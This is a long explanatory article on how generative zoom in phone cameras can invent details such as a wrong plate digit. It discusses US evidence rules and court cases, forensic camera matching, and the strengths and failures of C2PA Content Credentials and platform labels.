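A photo with invented detail can serve as evidence only of what the sensor recorded, and courts have little experience separating that from what a model added. Punnappurath and colleagues note that people treat pictures straight from a camera as authentic, and that forensic tools check for later editing or wholly synthetic images. A false digit produced by the phone itself may therefore go unchecked.

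### Three questions about one photo

Suppose a prosecutor offers the photo of the distant car as evidence against the owner of DEF-6765, when the real plate was DEF-8765. The court may have to decide whether this is the file the phone saved, whether it fairly shows the scene, and whether the process that made it is reliable. The phone and the photographer's testimony can easily settle the first question. The answer to the second is mixed, because the photo shows the car and the street correctly but gets one digit of the plate wrong. The third depends on how often this zoom gets such digits right, and perhaps nobody has measured that.

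American courts usually admit a photo after a witness who was there testifies that it is a fair and accurate picture of the scene. Such testimony works badly for AI zoom, because people zoom in on things they can't see clearly. For example, a photographer may remember a car's color but never have been able to read its license plate, so her belief that the photo looks right isn't evidence that the plate number in it is correct. If nobody saw the scene, as with a security camera, a party can instead show that the system produces accurate pictures, which makes the system's reliability the main issue.

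### What the American rules require

The Federal Rules of Evidence govern trials in US federal courts, and many states have similar rules. To authenticate an item under Rule 901(a), the party offering it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. Rule 901(b) gives examples of how to do this, including testimony from a witness with knowledge and proof that a process or system "produces an accurate result".

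Rule 901(b)(9) mixes authenticity with reliability. The Texas Law Review essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines this criticism.

Rule 702 sets a higher standard for expert testimony. The judge must find it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Rule 403 also lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value.

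| Question | Main federal rules | Result for the plate photo |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the file the phone saved? | 901(a) | Passes |
| Does it fairly show the scene? | 901(b)(1) and 403 | Passes for the car, fails for the digit |
| Is the process reliable? | 901(b)(9), or 702 with an expert | Fails without tests of similar plates |

The photo could still reach the jury, because Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses and the photographer isn't one. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, identified this gap for AI output in general. Its example is facial recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. Most people who take phone photos also press a button without knowing how the camera's software works.

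### The stalled rule on AI output

The committee proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply the Rule 702 standards to machine output offered without an expert. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026.

Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The committee's revision covers "artificial intelligence" instead, requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence. In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish this version for comment until technology experts had examined it.

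Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule would need more than three years to take effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI evidence project.

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin thinks American evidence rules are mostly adequate but agrees that they have a gap when non-experts present AI output (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). He proposes a solution based on the hearsay rule, which restricts second-hand statements. The committee thought that rule probably wouldn't apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

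Even if Rule 707 took effect, it might not cover phone photos. It would apply only to output that would need an expert if a witness testified to it. In a letter printed in the meeting papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the Justice Department argued that photos and videos fall outside this description because courts routinely admit them through ordinary witnesses who couldn't explain how the camera works. The Department also asked what would happen if a camera used "AI-powered stabilization tools" to make the image clearer, and warned that such questions could come up in any case.

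The letter is right about ordinary photos, but the comparison is weaker for a license plate number the camera invented. If a person drew the number they thought they saw in a blur, a court would probably treat the drawing as an opinion and ask how they arrived at it. A generative zoom does much the same thing, but the result looks like a recording. The draft rule doesn't settle which comparison a court should use.

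The draft's explanatory note lists what a judge should consider, including whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions, whether its output can be reproduced, and whether independent evaluators have access to it. Pro Zoom would do poorly on most of these. The phone's unenhanced copy helps, but without systematic tests a court would have no error rate to consider, and a software update could replace the model before trial.

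### A draft rule on deepfakes

The committee has also drafted, but not approved, a Rule 901(c) for deepfakes, which are fabricated media that are hard to tell from real ones. A party claiming that generative AI fabricated an item "in whole or in part" would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. According to the note, a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough at this second stage, because someone who was there may mistake a good fake for the real thing.

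The committee is holding the draft in reserve because few courts have faced the problem. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a survey of federal judges. Of the 931 who replied (a 45% response rate), 15 reported that someone had challenged a photo, video or recording as a deepfake. The count leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. Brinsa also cites a federal case in Texas in which an informant's fabricated recording led to an indictment. The public record doesn't suggest that a forensic examination exposed the fabrication, and nobody has established that the informant used AI.

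The draft is an awkward fit for invented detail. Its definition of generative AI, a system that emulates its input data to create "derived synthetic content", could cover a diffusion model in a camera. But it treats the whole picture as either authentic or not, and the plate photo shows a genuine car with an invented digit on its plate. A judge who excluded the photo would lose good evidence about the car, but admitting it without comment would let in a false number. A better ruling would admit the photo and bar anyone from using it to prove the plate number.

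### Disputes over enlarged video

The best-known courtroom argument about image processing arose at the trial of Kyle Rittenhouse in Kenosha, Wisconsin, in November 2021. He had shot three men, killing two, during unrest the year before. Prosecutors wanted to use pinch-to-zoom on an iPad to enlarge a video, to support their claim that he had pointed his rifle at people before the first shooting. The defence objected that Apple's software would use artificial intelligence to add predicted detail to the image, though the defence lawyer admitted he didn't understand the technology.

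Judge Bruce Schroeder ruled that the prosecution needed an expert to show that zooming would not alter the picture. He allowed a short break to find an expert, but the prosecution ultimately showed the video without the zoom. He later admitted an enlarged still prepared by a state crime laboratory analyst, after the defence had questioned the analyst about how the software filled in new pixels.

The objection was technically weak, because ordinary interpolation does not draw on learned expectations. But interpolation can still make a few ambiguous pixels look like a smooth, definite shape, so caution was reasonable with a hand or a gun barrel only a few pixels wide. The objection would have been much stronger against a generative zoom. The jury acquitted Rittenhouse, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

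*Washington v. Puloka* (2024) did involve a learned model. Joshua Puloka was charged with killing three people in a shooting outside a bar near Seattle in 2021. A bystander had filmed it on a phone, and the defence offered a version that a video producer had enhanced with AI software from Topaz Labs. The prosecution's forensic video analyst testified that the enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original and that the software had added and removed information.

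Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the AI-enhanced version of the video, though the original remained available. Washington uses the *Frye* test, which requires novel scientific methods to be generally accepted in the relevant field. He held that the relevant field was forensic video analysis, not film production, and found no evidence that analysts in that field accepted AI enhancement. He also found that the software used opaque methods to show what its model predicted, and that admitting the result could confuse the jury and lead to a trial within the trial.

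The enhanced version had 16 times as many pixels as the original, so most of them had no counterpart in it. Software can fill some of these pixels with real detail from neighbouring frames, but the court had no way to tell which ones. The ruling comes from a trial court and does not bind other courts. The court also relied on comparing the enhanced version with an original. If a phone applies the same kind of model before saving the file, there may be no original to compare.

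No reported court decision, in the US or elsewhere, appears to have depended on detail that a phone invented while taking a picture. Later disputes have mostly concerned entirely fabricated evidence. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), for example, a California judge dismissed a housing lawsuit after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfake testimony.

Canadian courts are also preparing for AI evidence. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes new guidance that applies existing principles, such as chain of custody and cross-examination, to media that may be synthetic. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that an Ontario committee is drafting rules that also cover deepfakes. The guidance and the draft rules deal mainly with fabricated media, which someone usually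 makes on purpose, whereas a phone can invent a digit without anyone intending to deceive.

### Enhanced pictures of suspects and shootings

After several recent shootings, AI-enhanced pictures circulated and people treated the invented detail in them as evidence. These pictures show how people react to invented detail, but they aren't evidence about phone cameras, because someone applied the AI tool after the photo was taken.

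After the killing of Charlie Kirk in Utah in September 2025, the FBI released blurry pictures of a person of interest. Social media users ran them through AI tools and posted sharper faces, which differed from one another. A Utah sheriff's office shared one of the enhanced versions.

In January 2026, after a masked immigration agent shot Renee Good in Minneapolis, users asked AI tools to remove the mask from images of him. The tools produced a plausible face, and people online accused men unconnected to the shooting. Later that month, an AI-enhanced still of the shooting of Alex Pretti, also in Minneapolis, spread widely, although one of the agents in it had no head. Senator Dick Durbin displayed it on the Senate floor, and his office later said staff had not realised it was altered.

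The picture spread despite an obvious error, the missing head. A slightly wrong jaw or digit is harder to notice, and when the camera itself adds the error, there is no blurry official picture to check it against.

### What forensic guidance assumes

The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) in the US and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) publish widely used guidance on enhancing images. Both tell examiners to preserve the original, work on a copy, and record their steps so that another trained person can repeat them. An examiner who brightens a dark doorway can then show the court the original, the adjustment and the result.

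A phone processes a photo before saving it, so the original that an examiner preserves may already include noise reduction, merging and learned enhancement, with no log of what each step changed. An examiner who follows the guidance perfectly can still present an invented digit, because careful handling shows only that nobody changed the file after the phone saved it.

### Matching a photo to a phone

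Examiners can sometimes tell which camera took a photo from tiny differences between its pixels. Some pixels respond slightly more strongly to the same light than others, and this pattern stays much the same for years. A simple model of a photo is

$$I = I_0 + I_0K + \Theta$$

where $I_0$ is the picture a perfect sensor would have produced, $K$ is the camera's pattern and $\Theta$ is all other noise. To estimate $K$, the examiner takes a series of photos $I_i$ with the camera, removes the noise from each with a filter $F$, and keeps what the filter removed, $W_i = I_i - F(I_i)$. These leftovers are combined as

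$$\hat K = \frac{\sum_i W_i I_i}{\sum_i I_i^2}$$

The examiner then checks whether the noise in the disputed photo follows the same pattern. Jessica Fridrich's group at Binghamton University, which developed the method, tested it in 2009 on more than a million photos from 6,896 cameras. The method missed about 2.4% of true matches and produced a false match in fewer than one in 40,000 comparisons.

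Most of those cameras did far less processing than a modern phone. Merging is one source of trouble. Suppose a phone merges eight frames with equal weight, and the user's hand has moved the image by a different number of whole pixels in each. The phone lines up the scene, which puts the sensor's pattern out of line. At any one position, only an eighth of the pattern's strength remains, while random noise falls to $1/\sqrt{8}$, or about 35%. Compared with that noise, the pattern is

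$$\frac{1/8}{1/\sqrt{8}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{8}} \approx 0.35$$

times as strong as in a single frame. Cropping and digital zoom also move the pattern, so the examiner has to work out the position and scale before comparing anything. A generative zoom may replace most of the fine noise altogether.

Phone processing can also cause false matches. If software leaves the same faint pattern in photos from every phone of one model, a comparison may pick up that pattern instead of the sensor's. Researchers at the University of Florence reported in 2021 that some recent phone models produced far more false matches than expected.

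Even a correct match could show the court only that a particular phone took the photo of the car, not whether the plate began with an 8.

### Should only sensor data count as authentic?

In *RAW Data*, Husseini and Dugelay suggest a narrower definition of authenticity, which would cover only what comes close to the light the sensor recorded, before the image signal processor changes it. They were trying to detect fake faces, particularly when an attacker replaces a face-recognition system's webcam feed with a manipulated video. Phones process pictures differently, which makes genuine ones harder for a detector to recognise.

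Their experiment doesn't show that real sensor data would help detect fakes. They had no large collection of RAW images, so they used a model built for one Huawei phone to estimate what the RAW versions of ordinary videos might have looked like. On one test collection, their detector rated a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random genuine video 94.23% of the time, against 93.18% for a similar method that used ordinary images. On another, it did so 69.42% of the time, against 72.42% for the other method. Chance would be 50%.

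As a rule for courts, the definition would exclude too many photos. Every JPEG has gone through demosaicing and white balance, and neither makes a photo misleading about whether a window was broken. The definition could also admit photos with invented detail, because a phone's RAW file may contain some. A court would learn more by asking how a particular detail got into the picture.

### What an invented plate, face or wound can support

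Forensic scientists often express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence would be under two explanations. For the first digit on the plate, it is

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{photo} \mid \text{8 on the plate})}{P(\text{photo} \mid \text{6 on the plate})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the photo doesn't favour either digit. The plate can influence the photo only through the sensor's readings $y$, so for either digit $s$,

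$$P(\text{photo} \mid s) = \int P(\text{photo} \mid y)\, p(y \mid s)\, dy$$

If two characters are equally likely to produce the sensor readings, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, however sharp the character looks in the photo. If an 8 and a B were equally likely beforehand, and the readings imply a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a B, the ratio is 1.5, which is very weak evidence. Small doubts like this about several characters add up to more doubt about the whole plate.

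The photo may still support other conclusions about the car, such as its color, type and position. An examiner can also simulate how a known plate would look through the same lens at the same distance, and compare the result with the unenhanced picture. A mismatch can rule the plate out. If the plate matches, many others may match too, and the examiner should say how many.

Police can use a doubtful license plate number as a lead, but they then need independent evidence, such as a toll record. A similar car with a similar number isn't enough, because a wide enough search is likely to find one by chance.

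An enlarged photo of a person can support a conclusion about clothing or hair color if those areas were large enough for the sensor to record, but it isn't safe to identify a stranger from the shape of the eyes or mouth. If police run a face with invented detail through recognition software, the software will search for real people who resemble the altered face. Showing the photo to a witness is also risky, because the witness may later remember the enhanced face instead of the one they saw.

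In photos of wounds, lost detail may be a greater danger than invented detail. People usually photograph injuries from close up, so the sensor can record plenty of detail, but skin smoothing could then remove a shallow scratch or a faint bruise. A photo that shows no bruise is therefore weak evidence that there was none, especially if it was taken with a selfie camera and a beauty filter. White balance can also change a bruise's color. If the photo was taken from far away with AI zoom, the model could turn a shadow into something that looks like a cut. A doctor's notes, or close-up photos with a ruler and color chart in the frame, would be much stronger evidence than a single snapshot.

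### What an examiner should ask for

The examiner's first request should be for the file from the phone itself, because messaging apps often compress pictures and remove their metadata. The other useful items are:

- any second copy the phone saved without the generative step, and any RAW file;
- other photos or video from the same moments, which may show the same detail from closer or at a lower zoom;
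- the phone's model, software version, zoom level and camera settings, including any beauty filter or automatic scene mode;
- the record of how the file was made, if the phone attached one;
- the phone, so that the examiner can take test photos before an update changes the camera software.

Test photos should match the original conditions as closely as possible. For the car, that means plates with known numbers at the same distance, in similar light and at the same zoom level. A handful of successes would not prove much. If the zoom really misread 1% of plates, the chance of getting 299 right in a row would be

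$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$$

An examiner would therefore need to test about 300 plates and find no mistakes to conclude, with the usual 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. That is a lot of work for one case, but a manufacturer or independent laboratory could run the test once for each phone model and major software version.

### When genuine photos are called fake

If phones process every picture, people may cite that processing to dismiss genuine photos. Researchers call this advantage for dishonest people the liar's dividend. *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules* (Mach, 2026) reports that Canadian lawyers expect more accusations that real evidence is fake. The US Justice Department worried that under Rule 707 a shrewd lawyer "could find complexity in the simplest of things".

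Courts already have ways to deal with unsupported claims that evidence is fake. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easily someone could fake a text message, because the defence had not connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal judge overturned a judgment for the defendant after the defendant's lawyer had told the jury, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". In *R. v. Medow* (2025), which the author Lee describes, an Ontario court accepted that deepfake technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated.

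Capture-time processing makes this harder because the person objecting may have some real evidence. Brinsa lists facts that Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, has suggested could support a deepfake claim under draft Rule 901(c). They include unexplained compression artefacts, a missing original file and "known use of generative AI tools" by the party offering the evidence. All three might apply to an honest person who zoomed past 30× on a recent Pixel and sent the picture through a messaging app.

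A judge can still tell whether an objection is serious by asking which detail is in dispute and how much of it the sensor recorded. On a phone with a focal length of 4.5 millimetres and pixels 1.5 micrometres wide, a face 15 centimetres wide spans about 150 pixels at three metres but only four or five at 100 metres. The fact that phones use AI is therefore little reason to doubt an identification from the closer photo, but good reason to doubt one from the distant photo.

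## What do Content Credentials say about changes made inside the camera?

Content Credentials show which software made a photo and whether it used generative AI, but not which parts of the picture the AI supplied. They are signed records that cameras and editing apps attach to files, following an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). If a recent Pixel had taken the zoomed photo of the distant car, a court could learn from the record that the phone had used generative AI on the picture, but not that the AI had changed the 8 on the licence plate to a 6.

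### How a phone signs a photo

The phone first writes a set of statements, called assertions, about the device and what it did to the picture. It then runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number:

$$h = H(m)$$

Here $m$ is the data that the record protects, which includes the pixels. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different $h$, and the function's designers meant it to be impractical to find a second file with the same one. The phone lists the assertions and the hash in a claim, $c$, and signs the claim with a secret number called a private key, $k$:

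$$s = \text{Sign}_k(c)$$

Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature $s$, but only the holder of the private key should be able to produce it. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which the phone embeds in the JPEG.

A public key doesn't reveal its owner, so the manifest also includes a certificate in which a certification authority confirms that the key belongs to a particular product, such as Google's camera app. Another certificate identifies the authority, and the chain ends at one that the checking software already trusts. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, makes the signer's identity the basis for deciding whether to trust a record.

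Certificates expire, which would eventually make old photos impossible to verify. To prevent this, a time-stamping service signs a record of when the photo's signature existed, so software can confirm years later that the phone signed the photo while its certificate was still valid.

If someone edits the photo, the editing app adds its own manifest to the earlier one. In *C2PA Investigations*, Bray (2025) examined a photo that a friend had taken with a Leica M11-P and that Bray had then edited in Adobe Lightroom. Lightroom's part of the record listed the crop and the exact settings for exposure and sharpening. Leica's part included 29 technical values, some of them wrong. The date was wrong because nobody had set the camera's clock, the focal length was zero, and the record named a lens adapter that the photographer was fairly sure he hadn't used.

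The camera had signed these errors along with everything else. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a valid signature shows that nobody has changed the statements since someone signed them with a particular key, but not that the statements were true.

To check a photo, software recalculates the hash and compares it with the signed one. Android Authority's *It's surprisingly easy to remove Google's digital AI watermark* (2025) tested this by swapping the records between a real photo and an AI-edited version of it. Google Photos reported that information was missing, modified or unrecognised, and the Content Credentials website reported that someone had tampered with the file.

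### An ordinary photo and a zoomed one

The part of the record that matters most for invented detail is the digital source type, a term from a standard list maintained by the press-standards body IPTC. IPTC (2024) defines three terms that could apply to a phone photo:

- **Digital capture:** a digital camera recorded the picture from a real-life source.
- **Multi-frame computational capture:** a camera recorded several frames and merged them automatically, using "digital signal processing techniques and/or non-generative AI".
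- **Edited using Generative AI:** someone or something used a generative model to add to, correct or enhance the picture.

IPTC introduced the term "computational capture" in September 2024 because phones usually merge several exposures, and "digital capture" describes a simpler camera. A separate term, "Created using Generative AI", covers wholly synthetic pictures.

Android Authority's reviewer compared the labels on ordinary Pixel 10 Pro photos with those on photos taken with the phone's generative zoom. Bray examined the underlying codes in an ordinary Pixel 10 photo and in one edited with Magic Eraser, Google's object-removal tool, but not in a zoomed photo. Google gives Magic Eraser edits and generative zoom photos the same visible label, so their codes are probably the same too.

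| | Ordinary photo | Photo at 100× zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Wording in Google Photos | "Media captured with a camera" | "Edited with AI tools" added |
| IPTC term | Multi-frame computational capture | Probably "Edited using Generative AI" |
| Code in the record | computationalCapture | Probably compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia |

Portraits, long exposures and Add Me pictures have a different phrase added to their credentials, "Edited with non-AI tools". This wording distinguishes generative AI from other processing. It doesn't show whether a scene was real, since Add Me pictures show scenes that never happened.

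Even that separation is uncertain, because computational capture allows non-generative AI and IPTC's definition gives no test for when a neural network counts as generative. Networks can invent detail without being diffusion models, as the green eye and the false galaxy textures showed. A maker could regard a network that sharpens the moon as non-generative and give its photos the same source type as any other merged burst.

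Bray found a milder version of this problem in Lightroom. He had used its AI tools to select the sky and the building in a photo so that he could adjust them separately. The record listed colour or exposure changes, cropping and drawing, but no AI. Bray thought this was acceptable because a skilled person could have made the same selections by hand. That argument works for a network that finds the edge of the sky, but not for one that adds texture to the sky.

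### How Google protects the Pixel's signatures

Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, write that the Pixel 10's camera app attaches credentials to every JPEG it takes. Bray found that the user can't turn this off. Google doesn't promise the same for RAW files.

The app has reached Assurance Level 2, the higher of two security ratings in C2PA's certification programme. Before Google's servers issue a certificate, they check that the request comes from a genuine phone, that the phone started up securely, and that the app is the registered one. They also check how recently the phone received security updates. The phone creates the private key inside a security chip designed to stop anyone from copying the key. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* calls the Pixel 10 the first device to reach this level. The rating covers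 the security of the signing process, so a phone could earn it even if its camera invents detail.

A Pixel uses each certificate to sign only one photo. If a phone used the same key for all its pictures, anyone could compare the keys and connect a photo posted anonymously with one posted under the owner's name. Google also keeps no log of internet addresses that could link a certificate to a user. The Leica record, by contrast, included the camera's serial number. Google's approach protects privacy, but a valid signature can show a court only that a genuine Pixel took the photo, not whose Pixel it was.

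Time stamps usually require an internet connection. The Pixel keeps a secure clock, separate from the one the user can change, and sets it regularly while the phone is online. As long as the phone stays switched on, it can produce its own signed time stamps, even offline. But when Bray inspected a Pixel 10 photo in September 2025, its time stamp was listed as "untrusted".

### Why Google labels every photo

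Isaac Reynolds, the Pixel camera manager, told Johnson that Google signs ordinary photos as well as AI edits because of the "implied truth effect". If only AI pictures carry a label, people may assume that a picture without one is real, even though someone may have removed the label. Lynch and Hanna therefore want people to sort media by whether it has verifiable proof of how it was made, instead of by whether it is AI or "not AI".

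The term comes from research on warnings about misinformation. Pennycook and colleagues found that when some posts carry a warning, people trust the others more because they assume fact-checkers have approved them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested for a similar effect with AI labels. They asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge whether claims in social media posts were true. Some posts had AI-generated pictures and others human-made ones. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

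People in the two groups with labels were more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made pictures and less likely to believe true claims that came with AI pictures. The labels helped only slightly with false claims that came with AI pictures. People rejected 84.9% of these when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues combined the two kinds of judgement into a measure of how well people separated true claims from false ones:

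$$d' = z(H) - z(FA)$$

$H$ is the share of true claims a person accepted, $FA$ is the share of false claims they accepted, and $z$ converts each share into a position on a bell curve. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, so labels made people slightly worse at the task overall.

These results support Google's worry about labelling only AI pictures, although they are about whether claims are true, and Google's worry is about whether pictures are AI-generated. They don't show that labelling everything solves the problem. The label "Media captured with a camera" might have an implied truth effect of its own if people take it to mean that the camera captured every detail. They would be wrong whenever a network that doesn't count as generative AI had invented some of the detail.

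### Which photos other makers sign

Google's policy also works only for its own phones. Android Authority lists Samsung's Galaxy S25 as another phone that uses C2PA, but doesn't specify which photos the phone signs. According to IPTC, many C2PA systems before the Pixel 10 focused on marking AI-generated content. If Samsung's does the same, an ordinary Galaxy photo has no record, just like an AI-edited one whose record someone has removed. Apple has developed an alternative in which the sensor signs its pixels.

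Dedicated cameras had Content Credentials before phones did, but most photographers couldn't use them. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with the feature in October 2023. *Google brings Content Credentials to phones for the first time* (2025) reports that Leica offered it to all buyers, while Nikon and Sony restricted theirs to news agencies. A week after Google's launch, Nikon opened its service to Z6III owners who registered online.

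These cameras sign professional photographers' pictures, which publishers most want to verify. A signature from a large camera with a long lens can also be more useful, because the lens may have recorded detail that a phone would have to invent. The signature doesn't record this difference, so only someone who knows the equipment can take it into account.

### One label for the whole picture

Google's label for a zoomed photo, "Edited with AI tools", is accurate but applies to the whole picture. Google tells users that the label refers to generative editing in which software creates new pixels, and that credentials can't establish whether a picture is real or fake. In the photo of the car, the label doesn't show that the sensor recorded the car's colour but not the first digit of the plate.

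The label can cover areas that the model didn't change, such as the people Pro Zoom detects and leaves unchanged. A viewer who sees only the label might doubt the pedestrians in a street scene as much as the bricks behind them. The wording is also the same whether someone used Magic Eraser to remove a crisp packet from a lawn or the phone redrew a distant building.

Meta, the owner of Instagram, had trouble with such a broad label in 2024. It put "Made with AI" on any picture whose metadata contained certain AI tags, even if the photographer had made only a small adjustment. Photographers protested, and Meta changed the label in July and again in September, as PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) describes.

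A map of the altered pixels would be more useful, and researchers have proposed ways for cameras to save one. It is less clear how to present it to viewers. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) notes that most research on AI labels has looked at the labels and their explanations, not at how to connect disclosure to the specific regions AI has altered.

### When a Nikon signed an AI image

A camera can also sign a picture that didn't come from its own sensor. Nikon launched its Content Credentials service for the Z6III on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a fault on 4 September. The fault was in the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several exposures into one picture. The photographer Adam Horshack first used this mode to make his Z6III sign a photo from a camera without C2PA. He then generated a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's RAW format, and got the Z6III to sign an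 exact digital copy.

Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would revoke the certificates already in their cameras. This should have made the pug picture fail every check. But PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the verification tools did not, by default, check whether a certificate had been revoked. When Horshack made them check, his pictures failed.

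The problem lasted long after the original fault. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) date the revocation to November 2025 in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. More than six months later, they found that Adobe's checking tool still showed a valid signature on an AI image signed this way. Another tool showed the signature as invalid, and neither showed the revocation.

Horshack gave the camera a false picture and the camera signed it, so he didn't need to break the signature. When a phone signs a photo that contains an invented digit, the false content comes from the phone's own software, so revoking certificates and fixing security holes would not help.

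### How reliable are the checks?

Golaszewski and colleagues, including researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and the US National Security Agency, also analysed the standard. They found that an attacker could replace a photo's time stamp because nothing in the signed data refers to it. A checking tool then displayed the altered date without a warning.

A photo's location can be falsified too. The Pixel 10 Pro leaves the GPS position outside the protected data, since C2PA lets users remove private information later without invalidating the signature. Golaszewski and colleagues inserted a false position into a Pixel photo, and a checking tool displayed it without detecting the change. A court that relied on a valid record for a photo's time and place could therefore be wrong about both.

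The records may not last as long as intended either. C2PA says software can validate a signature indefinitely if it has a trusted time stamp. Yet a picture from a trial by Arizona's secretary of state passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

The certification programme is also disputed. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, says the programme checks that products create, sign and read records correctly. Golaszewski and colleagues say it relies largely on companies' reports about their own products and doesn't examine source code. They call C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence. Google adopted some of their suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro, and C2PA adopted some in version 2.3 of the standard. Version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of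 the remaining concerns.

Most of these attacks require someone to alter a file deliberately, and checking tools could prevent many of them by looking up revoked certificates.

### Records that never reach the viewer

Removing credentials takes much less skill than forging them. Android Authority's reviewer used a single command to delete them from a photo taken at 100× zoom, leaving the date and camera details in place. Neither the phone nor the Content Credentials website then showed any sign of AI. Missing credentials are a clue that someone may have tampered with a Pixel 10 photo, but only to a viewer who knows that the phone signs every JPEG.

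Records also disappear when nobody intends to deceive. A screenshot creates a new picture without the old record, and social networks routinely remove metadata, partly to protect privacy. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), journalists generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had credentials, and uploaded it to eight platforms. All eight removed the record, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

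Andrew Jenks, C2PA's executive chair, replied that people need access to information about how content was made and that the industry "must continue evolving our approaches". A Google spokesperson said adoption would take time.

The publication Indicator ran a larger test, posting 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the leading figures behind C2PA, acknowledged that "display on platforms is inconsistent". He said that many platforms read the records internally without showing them to users, and that he expected more to start displaying them in the coming months.

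By March 2026, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all of Indicator's samples from OpenAI, but IPTC reports that technical differences still caused failures. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's records but not Google's, because the two companies used different versions of the standard. Instagram seemed to read ordinary IPTC metadata but not C2PA records, which were the only place the Pixel 10 put its source type.

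Both tests used wholly synthetic media, so they don't show how platforms would label a real photo with invented detail, but they do show that such a photo could easily lose its label before it reaches viewers. A zoomed photo without its record looks like any other picture, and people who receive it may not have the unenhanced copy that stayed on the phone.

In May 2026, Google said that its Gemini app could now read C2PA records and that Search and Chrome would follow in the coming months, according to TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* (2026). Meta also plans to use credentials to label pictures taken with a camera on Instagram. SecurityBrief writes that Instagram would label photos taken on Pixel phones as authentic.

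That plan leaves Instagram without a good label for photos taken with Pro Zoom. Labeling the photo of the car as authentic will give people more reason to believe the false plate number, while labeling it as AI may make them doubt that the car was there at all.

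## Can a phone preserve or recover what the sensor recorded?

A phone can recover what its sensor recorded only if it saved that record, or enough information to rebuild it, when someone took the photo. For the distant car, the record would show a blur on the licence plate where the phone put a 6, and people who saw the blur would know not to rely on the number. The record still wouldn't show the plate's actual 8, because the lens never resolved it.

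The oldest option is to save a RAW file. Google's phones also keep an unenhanced copy of photos taken with the generative zoom. Apple has gone further with a signed "digital negative", and researchers have proposed saving a map of the doubtful pixels or a small neural network that undoes the enhancement.

### Why a RAW file is only a partial answer

iPhones have two formats with "RAW" in their names, and they contain different things. Apple's *Implement high resolution photo capture* (2026), a talk for app developers, describes Bayer RAW as minimally processed data straight from the sensor. ProRAW combines the flexibility of RAW with the iPhone's own image processing, so it is further from the sensor's readings. On other phones too, a RAW file is often a merged burst, which could contain invented detail if a generative model did the merging.

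Software has to demosaic even a pure RAW file before anyone can look at it, and different software gives different results. PetaPixel's *Apple’s RAW Processing is Finally Evolving After a Decade* (2026) reports that Apple's latest RAW software changes sharpness, colour and noise reduction. According to RedShark News, Apple's own apps use the new version automatically, and it also works on photos already in a user's archive. The same file can therefore look different after an update. An examiner who relies on a RAW file should record which program and version turned it into a picture, although a change in appearance doesn't mean that the new software invents detail.

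RAW files also lack built-in proof of where they came from. The photographer who fooled Nikon's Z6III did it by converting an AI-generated picture to Nikon's RAW format.

### Apps that process less

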